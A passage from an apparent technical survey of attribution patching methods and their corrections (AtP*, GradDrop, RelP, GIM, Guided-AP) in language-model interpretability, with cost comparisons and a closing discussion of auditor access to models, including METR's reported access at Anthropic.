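For a single prompt, one correction method uses up to 256 exact measurements per layer of MLP neurons. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and measures 64 neurons drawn evenly from these groups. It then adds the median error of this sample to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 measurements replace the largest estimates with exact effects.

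Correcting every neuron's estimate by the median error of a sample works if most neurons' errors have the same sign and a similar size. Suppose the sample contains errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25. The median, 0.03, is close to the errors of the two typical neurons, while the mean, 0.10, would shift their estimates too far. In the experiments, the median beat the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

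Guided-AP was compared with a baseline that used the same running time to measure exactly the effects of the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons in each of three layers, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's on IOI, 26% lower on factual prompts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. On two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 11% to 24% lower.

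The next table compares it with derivative-based corrections on 30 prompts per task. The error is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of absolute true effects.

| Method | IOI | Factual | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474 | 1.828 | 1.404 |
| Largest estimates measured exactly | 1.292 | 1.725 | 0.909 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 1.321 | 1.758 | 1.029 |
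| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 1.313 | 1.757 | 0.928 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.313 | 1.757 | 0.924 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952 | 1.230 | 0.723 |

The researchers applied the derivative-based methods to only 256 neurons per layer. With several steps or points, these methods came close to exact measurement, so they seem to have corrected the estimates for those neurons almost completely. Most of the remaining error was spread over the other 14,000 or so neurons, which only Guided-AP's shift corrected. However, even uncorrected attribution patching was off by less than 2%. Both Guided-AP and exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for estimating many small effects than for finding the most important neurons.

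### Reusing errors across prompts

Guided-AP can also correct for the typical error in each attention head's estimate on a task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and calculated the mean error of the estimates for each measured head. They then added this error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, without making any exact measurements on those prompts.

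Such a correction helps if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the true average error is 0.3, a correction of 0.5 reduces the error to 0.2, but a correction of 0.7 increases it to 0.4. The average error is not enough to decide which heads to measure exactly, because errors on different prompts can cancel. A head with errors of +3 and −3 on two prompts needs no correction to its average, but its individual estimates are among the most useful to check.

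On factual prompts, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although it covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. Using the measured effects directly as the averages, instead of learning the errors, gave 6 to 15 times more error across the tasks. The correction gave no clear improvement on subject-verb agreement, and it raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that the researchers had measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, and a head's errors on those prompts may not be typical of its errors on others.

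They also tried learning the average errors from second derivatives. They repeated the joint Hessian-vector product with randomly chosen signs for each head's change, so that the interactions between heads cancel on average. This covers every head and avoids the selection problem. It lowered the error by about 8% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual prompts, it lowered the error by 46% in both models, clearly less than the exact measurements did.

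## Errors from attention and cancellation, and changes to the backward pass

Attribution patching can be wrong when the softmax in a transformer's attention head passes back almost no gradient to the scores that decide where the head attends. It can also be wrong when a component affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel, because a small error in either estimate then hides the component's effect. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by recomputing the difficult step exactly or by replacing the gradient with a different backward rule.

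### Why the softmax blocks gradients

Let aⱼ be the score that an attention head gives to position j, sⱼ the weight that the softmax computes from it, and gⱼ the gradient of M at that weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient at the attention score as

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

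where the sum runs over the other positions. Raising one score increases its own weight and lowers all the others, so only the differences between positions matter.

If the head attends almost entirely to position j, every other weight sₖ is tiny, so the gradient is close to zero. This is called saturation. Suppose two positions have scores (10, 0) and values (1, 0), and M is the head's output. The first weight is 0.99995, and the gradient at its score is 0.000045. If we lower that score to 0, attribution patching predicts that the output will fall by 0.00045, but it falls by 0.5.

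The gradient also vanishes when the head attends to several positions that make the same contribution, because gⱼ − gₖ is then zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The table gives an example with three positions, whose scores are (5, 5, 0) and values are (1, 1, 0).

| Change | Output | True effect | Estimate from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9966 | | |
| One high score lowered to 0 | 0.9934 | −0.0033 | −0.0084 |
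| Both high scores lowered to 0 | 0.6667 | −0.33 | −0.017 |

Lowering one high score moves its weight mostly to the other high-scoring position, which has the same value. Lowering both has an effect 100 times as large. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient must be small in such cases. If gⱼ is the same at every position with a weight above some threshold ε, the gradient at any of these positions' scores is at most

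ε × sⱼ × Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|

with the sum over the positions below the threshold. In the example, we can set ε to the third position's weight of 0.0034. The bound is then 0.0017, which is exactly the gradient.

Activation patching would find the important score in the saturated head, since changing that score alone has a large effect. In the self-repair example, even activation patching finds almost no effect. Estimating the effects of single patches more accurately therefore corrects the error caused by saturation but not the one caused by self-repair.

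### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed a correction for queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Ordinary attribution patching approximates everything after a query or key by a straight line. The corrected version computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only from there on:

estimate = Σₖ (patched weightₖ − clean weightₖ) × gₖ

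In the saturated example, the weights change from (0.99995, 0.00005) to (0.5, 0.5), and the gradients with respect to the weights are the values, 1 and 0, so the estimate is −0.5, which is correct. For one high score in the self-repair example, the estimate of −0.0033 is also correct, but it still doesn't show that the two scores matter together.

The correction for queries recomputes the attention weights using queries from the corrupted run and keys from the clean run. Keys are harder to correct because every later position attends to them. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But patching one key changes only one score per query, and the other weights for that query all change by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues use a procedure that takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, like attention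 itself. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

They tested this on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, using a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. Many of the components that attribution patching had badly underrated were queries and keys whose replacement strongly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these errors.

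### When two effects cancel

A component's output affects the logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect of patching it is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of +0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, at −0.9975, the estimated total is +0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradients through that layer. They sum the absolute values of each component's estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. They subtract one because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is blocked.

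In a four-layer network, suppose the component from the example is in the first layer and its indirect effect passes through the third:

| Blocked layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.0025 |

The GradDrop score is 1.005 / 3 = 0.335, almost seven times the true effect of 0.05. The estimate is inaccurate, but GradDrop's purpose is to rank such components high enough for someone to check them by activation patching.

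Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation caused the errors they observed by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons that GradDrop had moved up sharply. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, two indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

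### What AtP\* achieved in 2024

Kramár and colleagues combined both corrections in a method they called AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron, query, key, value and head output at each token position as a separate component. At this level of detail, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

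They measured how many forward passes it takes to find the K components with the largest true effects. The search computes the estimates, then patches components one by one, starting with the highest estimate. A component ranked too high wastes one pass, but a component ranked too low can add many more. If the tenth most important component is 50,000th on the list, confirming the top ten takes 50,000 patches.

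By this measure, plain attribution patching clearly beat the gradient-free alternatives, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. AtP\* improved on it for single pairs of prompts. The remaining errors of AtP\* mattered much less when the target was only 90% of the important components, so only a few components caused them. Results were only somewhat worse when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated passages of text, which makes almost everything differ between the two runs.

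GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another. They therefore recommended the full AtP\* for single pairs. For many pairs, they recommended the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. These recommendations are based on a few prompt sets and one family of models. The researchers also evaluated only the rankings, not how close the scores were to the true effects.

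In Zhang and Wang's later test on Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. The comparison may not reflect the original method, because they wrote their own version of AtP\*. They describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block gradients through one whole layer at a time.

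### Bounding the effect of missed components

Even with both corrections, an important component could still rank too low. Kramár and colleagues use random sampling to limit how large the effect of such a component could be:

1. Choose a random subset of components, patch all of them at once, and record the change in the output score. Repeat this many times.
2. For each component, compare the average change in runs that included it with the average change in runs that did not. The difference estimates its effect.
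3. For each component outside the top K, use the variation between runs to find the largest effect that is still plausible at a chosen confidence level.
4. Take the largest of these values as the bound.

Suppose the average change is −0.30 with a component in the subset and −0.28 without it. The component's estimated effect is then −0.02. If the standard error is 0.01, we can rule out an effect larger than about 0.043 in size with 99% confidence.

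The method assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up and that the measurements are approximately normally distributed. Redundant attention scores violate the first assumption, since patching two of them together has a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The resulting bias is small if each subset contains only a small share of the components. Sampling takes relatively little compute for a study of many prompt pairs, because every run can use a different pair.

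### Layer-wise relevance propagation

AtP\* still estimates the effect of one patch. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, instead divides the output score among the components of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same. A component's share is called its relevance.

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and has a relevance of 8. Its inputs contributed 6 and −2 to its output of 4. LRP divides the relevance in the same proportions, so x₁ gets 12 and x₂ gets −4. Dividing these by the activations gives coefficients of 4 and −2, which play the role of gradients. For linear steps like this one, the basic rule is the same as gradient times activation. (Variants of the rule suppress small contributions or emphasise positive ones.)

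The total generally changes at nonlinear steps, where gradient times activation need not equal the output. For example, GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1, the output is −0.159, but the slope is −0.083, so gradient times activation is +0.083. If we treat Φ(x) as a constant, the slope becomes 0.159 and the product is −0.159, matching the output.

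Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use LRP coefficients in place of gradients in attribution patching. The result is RelP, the score that Arora and colleagues used to select neurons. It needs no more passes than attribution patching and alters the backward pass in four places:

| Operation | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treats the divisor as constant | The divisor's response can cancel the relevance of the whole vector |
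| GELU and similar functions | Treats the factor multiplying the input as constant | The slope does not reflect the size of the output |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constant | Inputs affect both the weights and the values, which breaks the total |
| Product of two signals | Halves the gradient to each signal | Each signal would otherwise get credit for the whole product |

For normalisation, this is the same freezing that attribution graphs use.

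Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching in eight models, using 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification (IOI). For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP was also clearly better for the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. Correlation does not measure whether the scores have the right size, but the difference for MLP outputs is large enough to matter for any ranking.

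RelP also selected sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using the autoencoders from Marks and colleagues. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP did better for circuits of neurons.

LibraGrad, a method for image transformers by Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), removes some gradient paths and rescales others to restore FullGrad's exact formula. It changes the backward pass through attention, normalisation, self-gated activation functions such as GELU, and products. Mehri and colleagues reported that it improved gradient-based image maps across eight architectures and four datasets. This evidence does not cover patching individual heads.

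### GIM: crediting components that act together

Edin and colleagues argue that redundant components deserve credit even when removing either one alone changes nothing. They use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would kill him. Preventing only one shot does not save him, so neither soldier is responsible if we judge by single interventions.

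Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three parts of the backward pass, starting with the softmax. GIM leaves the forward pass alone but computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a number T above 1 before exponentiating them. This spreads the weights more evenly, so positions with different values have more influence on the gradient. For the scores (5, 5, 0), a temperature of 2 raises the gradient at each high score from 0.0017 to 0.0095. The estimated effect of lowering either high score to 0 becomes −0.047, and the two estimates add up to −0.095. This is closer to the actual joint effect of −0.33 than the ordinary gradient's total of −0.017, but each estimate is now 14 times the actual effect of lowering that score alone.

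GIM also freezes the divisor in normalisation steps, as RelP does. Removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation amplifies what remains. Freezing the divisor leaves this amplification out of the attribution.

The last change halves gradients at products, including the product of queries and keys. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with a single number X = 3 that feeds both a query and a key. The query is 4X = 12, the key is 5X = 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to 0 therefore lowers the product by 180. The gradient with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the linear estimate of the decrease is 120 × 3 = 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, already used this rule.

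Edin and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient in edge attribution patching with GIM to find circuits. They tested this on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They report the best results to date on its circuit track, ahead of methods including integrated gradients and directly patching every edge.

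They also used GIM to score input tokens. One measure was comprehensiveness, how much the prediction suffers when one removes the highest-scoring tokens. On a fact-checking dataset, the results for five models were:

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
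| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GIM and AttnLRP performed similarly, and both did far better than the two older methods. Much of GIM's gain came from combining frozen normalisation with halved products, which worked much better together than separately. The softmax change helped further in most models but sometimes worsened the scores for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues chose this change partly by testing what gave faithful scores, and they acknowledge that it may help for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

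### The altered gradient is not a derivative

One objection to all these methods is that their coefficients no longer describe how the network responds to a small change. Unlike the true gradient, which does this by definition, an altered gradient may be wrong however small the change is. The table compares the methods on the earlier normalisation example, the product of query and key, and GELU.

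| Operation | Change | True effect | Gradient | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (3, 4) to (4, −3) | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Normalisation | (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) | 0 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Product | 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| Product | 3 to 2.7 | −34.2 | −36 | −18 |
| GELU | −1 to 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| GELU | −1 to −1.1 | +0.009 | +0.008 | −0.016 |

The altered rules are exact for the large changes here but wrong for the small ones. They are exact for the product and for GELU because the replacement is zero, which a patch from another prompt usually is not. The normalisation example is more realistic because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the clean and corrupted vectors often have similar lengths but different directions. The divisor then hardly changes, so freezing it is a good approximation.

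Patches are usually large, so most users don't need accuracy for tiny changes. This weakens the objection, and the results for MLP outputs show that an altered rule can predict real patches much better than the gradient does.

But giving up the derivative has other disadvantages. Taking more steps along a path no longer brings the estimate closer to the true effect, and the error bounds for second-order correction do not apply. As with DeepLIFT, the scores can also depend on how the code computes a function. For example, the rule for products halves the gradient of x² if the code computes it as x times x, but not if the code uses a squaring function.

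Freezing the attention weights is the most drastic change. As in attribution graphs, it hides why heads attend where they do. RelP gives a score of zero to every query and key, and to any other component that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend. GIM keeps a gradient through the softmax for this reason.

### Why GIM helps with circuits but not with single heads

In Zhang and Wang's head-by-head tests, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, which seems to contradict Edin and colleagues' results for circuits. The table shows each method's error for the five heads with the largest true effects and the percentage of those heads it identified.

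| Model and task | Error, attribution patching | Error, GIM | Heads found, attribution patching | Heads found, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 54.71 | 87.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 41.35 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 25.65 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 71.35 | 46.2 | 24.4 |

GIM reduced the error on only one combination of task and model, Greater-Than on GPT-2 small. It found fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, which tested the top five and the top ten heads on each of nine combinations.

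Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Zhang and Wang patch one head and don't intervene on the rest of the network. A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so its result depends on the joint effects of the omitted edges.

In the self-repair example, each high attention score has an individual effect of only 0.0033. A method that estimates individual effects correctly may therefore rank the edges behind both attention scores near the bottom and leave them all out of the circuit, which would lower the output by 0.33. GIM gives these edges higher attribution scores, which makes it more likely that at least one of them stays in the circuit. A head-by-head test counts these attribution scores as errors because they are many times larger than the individual effects.

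The rule for products has a similar consequence. If we set X to 0 only where it enters the query, or only where it enters the key, the product falls from 180 to 0. Ordinary gradients correctly estimate a fall of 180 for each patch. GIM estimates 90 for each, which is wrong for the individual patches, but the two estimates add up to 180, the effect of setting X to 0 in both places.

This explanation fits the evidence, and Zhang and Wang also attribute the difference to the two goals. But neither paper isolates the effect of the goal by scoring the same components with the same code against both single and joint patches. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM only as a change to the softmax gradient, so it is unclear whether their tests included the frozen normalisation and halved products.

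Another of their own results also favours GIM. In the comparison on Pythia-410M that included AtP\*, GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That test used 20 prompts and counted every head equally, so GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads while making those for the most important heads worse. The evidence favours plain attribution patching over GIM for predicting the effect of patching a particular important head. GIM has the better results so far for choosing a circuit, though these come from the researchers who developed it.

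## What the methods cost and what access they need

Attribution patching scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Some of its refinements take about as much computation, while others take more than activation patching, the measurement they approximate.

### Passes per pair of inputs

The table gives the number of passes for one clean and one corrupted input. N is the number of components, L is the number of layers, and m and S are numbers of steps along a path.

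| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 | Components |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | Constant |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | Constant |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | Constant |
| EAP-IG | m + 1 | m | Steps |
| AtP\* | 2, plus less than 2 for the softmax | L + 1 | Layers |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 2 | N + 1 | Components |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | S × N + 2 | S × N | Steps × heads |

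Activation patching needs one run for the original output score, one to save the replacement activations, and one for each component. The last step of EAP-IG is the clean run, so in addition to its steps it needs only one forward pass, on the corrupted input.

AtP\* needs an additional backward pass for each of the network's L layers because its GradDrop step blocks one layer at a time. Blocking a layer changes only the gradients in that layer and earlier ones, so one can reuse the later layers' gradients from the ordinary backward pass. Kramár and colleagues point out that this reduces the L additional passes to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2, or 6.5 in a network with 12 layers.

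GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons at each token position. Patching them one at a time takes 144 forward passes for the heads and 36,864 for the neurons at one position. Patching each neuron separately at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 552,960. Attribution patching needs the same three passes in each case.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so Nanda counts the method as roughly four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads separately at 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times as many. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because one can first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads position by position. If 20 heads mattered, this would take 1,200 + 20 × 100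 = 3,200 passes, and attribution patching would be 800 times faster.

The difference is also large for edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences for indirect object identification (IOI). Patching every edge on every pair takes over 32 million forward passes, while EAP-IG with five steps takes 6,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes. Syed and colleagues left activation patching out of their tests on GPT-2 small because it needed too much computation. (They also write that the number of passes for ACDC grows exponentially with the number of components. But ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number grows roughly with the square.)

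### When the estimate costs more than the measurement

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so running integrated gradients on one head at a time, with ten steps each, takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters, and they did not run it. Their one-step second-order correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models of this size.

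Exact patching is the most relevant alternative to the correction, although the correction looks efficient next to integrated gradients on every head. Patching a head takes one forward pass and measures exactly the effect that integrated gradients approximates. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, ten steps of integrated gradients need 30 times as much computation as patching. Since integrated gradients on every head would take an estimated 25 GPU-days, patching them all would take about 20 GPU-hours, which is within the range for the correction. Zhang and Wang also had to patch the heads in these models to find out how large the errors were.

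Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head in one part of the paper and two per prompt in another, so it is unclear how many the correction used. Integrated gradients should take about 5 times as long as the correction if it used two passes per head, and about 5,120 times as long if it used two per prompt. The paper's figures differ by a factor of 21 to 250, which fits neither count. The table above assumes a separate product for each component, which an accurate correction requires.

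Averaging gradients along a path takes less computation when many components change together than when each sublayer is handled separately. In GPT-2 small, the sublayer-by-sublayer method that Marks and colleagues used for features would take 240 forward and backward passes, ten for each of 24 sublayers. EAP-IG takes about five, and Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly.

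### What pass counts leave out

The software has to store every layer's activations for a backward pass, whereas it can discard them as it goes if it runs only a forward pass. Attribution patching also needs the activations from the second run, and the second-order correction uses still more memory to record the backward pass.

Scoring edges can take much more memory than scoring components. A simple implementation of EAP keeps the change in every sender's output in memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 senders, and each writes a vector of 4,096 entries to the residual stream. At four bytes per entry, this takes 17 MB per token, or 17 GB for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For comparison, the model's weights take about 16 GB at two bytes each. Storing each head's output as the 128 entries it has before the head projects it into the residual stream reduces the 17 GB to about 1 GB.

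The edge scores themselves take up little space if one sums them over token positions. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way as in GPT-2 small, and their scores take up about 6 MB. Keeping separate scores for 1,000 positions takes about 6 GB.

Feature dictionaries also need memory, and they must be trained before anyone can compute a score. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, and Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features. Each feature needs one vector to detect it and one to write it back, so one autoencoder has about 2 × 64 × 512² = 33.6 million weights. The transformer layer whose activations it describes has about 3 million.

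All pass counts are per input pair, and Hanna and colleagues used between 190 and 2,000 pairs per task. With many pairs, most of the computation usually goes into checking the scores. On 1,000 pairs, attribution patching takes as much computation as 4,000 forward passes, while patching the 100 highest-scoring components takes 100,000. If the components are whole layers and the prompts are short, researchers can patch every component directly, and Kramár and colleagues say their method offers no benefit in such cases.

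Zhang and Wang measured how long edge scoring takes. The table gives the time in seconds for 100 examples on a single GPU.

| Method | GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 179,749 edges |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| EAP-IG | 4.9 | not listed |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 4.5 | 8.8 |

On GPT-2 small, five steps took less time than one, so these times must depend on more than the number of passes. The differences hardly matter here, because testing the circuits at ten sizes took another 12 to 24 minutes whichever method produced the scores. The implementation can matter more than the method. In a different test on GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang needed 0.4 seconds per prompt for attribution patching, 25 times as long as EAP took per example. Processing many examples at once probably explains much of this difference.

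### Three levels of access

These methods also require more access to the network than its users normally have.

| Access | Methods it allows | What they can score |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the input and comparing outputs | Inputs |
| Reading and replacing activations | Ablation and activation patching | Inputs and components |
| Gradients as well | All the gradient methods described here | Inputs and components, with far fewer passes |

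Querying a network for its outputs cannot show what a component contributes, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x), and one network outputs M = 2h₁ while the other outputs M = h₁ + h₂. At x = 3, M is 6 in both, but setting h₁ to zero lowers M by 6 in the first network and by 3 in the second.

Someone who can replace activations but cannot compute gradients could estimate the gradients by slightly changing each activation value and rerunning the network. This takes a forward pass for every value, so it is no faster than patching. The main benefit of access to gradients is therefore speed. RelP and GIM require more than ordinary gradients because they change how the backward pass works. EAP-IG requires feeding the network blends of two prompts' embeddings, which cannot be entered as text.

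Anyone who has the weights can run both forward and backward passes, so the second and third levels of access are usually available together. White-box access normally covers both, and black-box access means access to outputs only.

### Input maps with and without gradients

Both kinds of access allow scores for inputs, so we can compare the results. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) does this for image classifiers. Its main measure is also called faithfulness, but differs from the one for circuits. It is high if the class probability rises quickly when one adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring, and falls quickly when one removes them from the full image in the same order.

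They also proposed FORGrad, a way to improve gradient maps. Many image networks contain max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest activation in each small block. The gradient flows back only to that activation's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the map. FORGrad filters such fine patterns out of the gradient. The table shows results for ResNet-50, with the time each method took for 100 images.

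| Method | Uses gradients | Faithfulness | With FORGrad | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | Yes | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.24 | 0.31 | 43 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.23 | 0.37 | 47 |
| VarGrad | Yes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 42 |
| Grad-CAM | In the last layers | 0.31 | not tested | 5 |
| Covering one region at a time | No | 0.20 | – | 368 |
| Sobol | No | 0.34 | – | 578 |
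| RISE | No | 0.41 | – | 626 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary between copies. Sobol and RISE cover many random regions at once and compare the outputs.

RISE produced the best result without access to the network's internals, but it took 13 times as long as SmoothGrad. White-box access therefore made maps much faster to compute but did not guarantee better ones. Even without the filter, VarGrad matched or beat every black-box method except RISE.

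The improvement from FORGrad is probably somewhat overstated, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the strength of the filter to maximise faithfulness, though they used other images to choose it. The filter hardly changed a second measure, the correlation between the scores of random groups of pixels and the effect of removing them, and it helped less on a vision transformer. The black-box methods may have an advantage, since they change pixels in much the same way as the test does. The study predates RelP and GIM, so it provides little evidence about how current gradient methods for language models compare with black-box ones.

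### Open and closed models

Developers have all three levels of access to their own models. Anyone can get the same access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights, but users of closed models generally see only outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of likely tokens. Outside researchers have therefore mostly studied open-weight models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, while the attribution results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models came from those companies.

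Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the memory to load them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Zhang and Wang ran their experiments on L40S GPUs, which have 48 GB of memory each, and just holding those weights would take more than 40 of them.

A result from an open model may not hold for a closed one, even if both behave the same way. Their components do not correspond, so the fifth head in the fourth layer of one model may have nothing in common with the head at the same position in the other. The models may also distribute the computation differently across their components, as in the example of the two networks with the same outputs.

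The scores' accuracy also varies between models. On IOI, Zhang and Wang's one-step correction more than doubled the error for the five most important heads in Pythia-410M, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B it reduced the error from 14.8% to 5.7%. Results are more likely to carry over between models with similar architectures and training, but outsiders often don't know enough about a closed model to judge how similar it is. From outputs alone, they can check whether the model behaves the same way, but not whether the same kinds of components produce that behaviour.

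### The case for giving auditors more access

One response is to give outside auditors the access that developers have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box access allows much more scrutiny than outputs alone, for example by letting auditors interpret a model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations. Because the type of access strongly affects what an audit can find, they want auditors to disclose what access they had. They think auditors can be given greater access with minimal security risks.

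*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum requirement, partly because black-box audits work for any kind of model and show how the system behaves in use. Component scores do not replace this evidence, because they explain an output without showing how often the system produces it.

The same paper observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. This gives developers a reason to be cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report from October 2026. But the same information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks.

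Attribution scores might allow a compromise. The developer could run the auditor's code on its own computers and share only the scores, so the weights would never leave the company. But a score for every head in every layer reveals how many layers and heads the model has. The developer could hide which component each score belongs to, although the auditor would then find it harder to check the highest-scoring components by patching.

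### What the evaluators have received so far

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

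METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require limited redactions from METR but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

Reports differ on whether METR can see the model's architecture, which matters for any method that scores components. NDTV lists the architecture as still off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists certain architecture details among the things Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, also describes the restriction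 as a limit on publication.

None of the three reports mentions weights, activations or gradients. The internal tools may well provide them, but the public descriptions do not show whether METR could run even one ablation on Claude.

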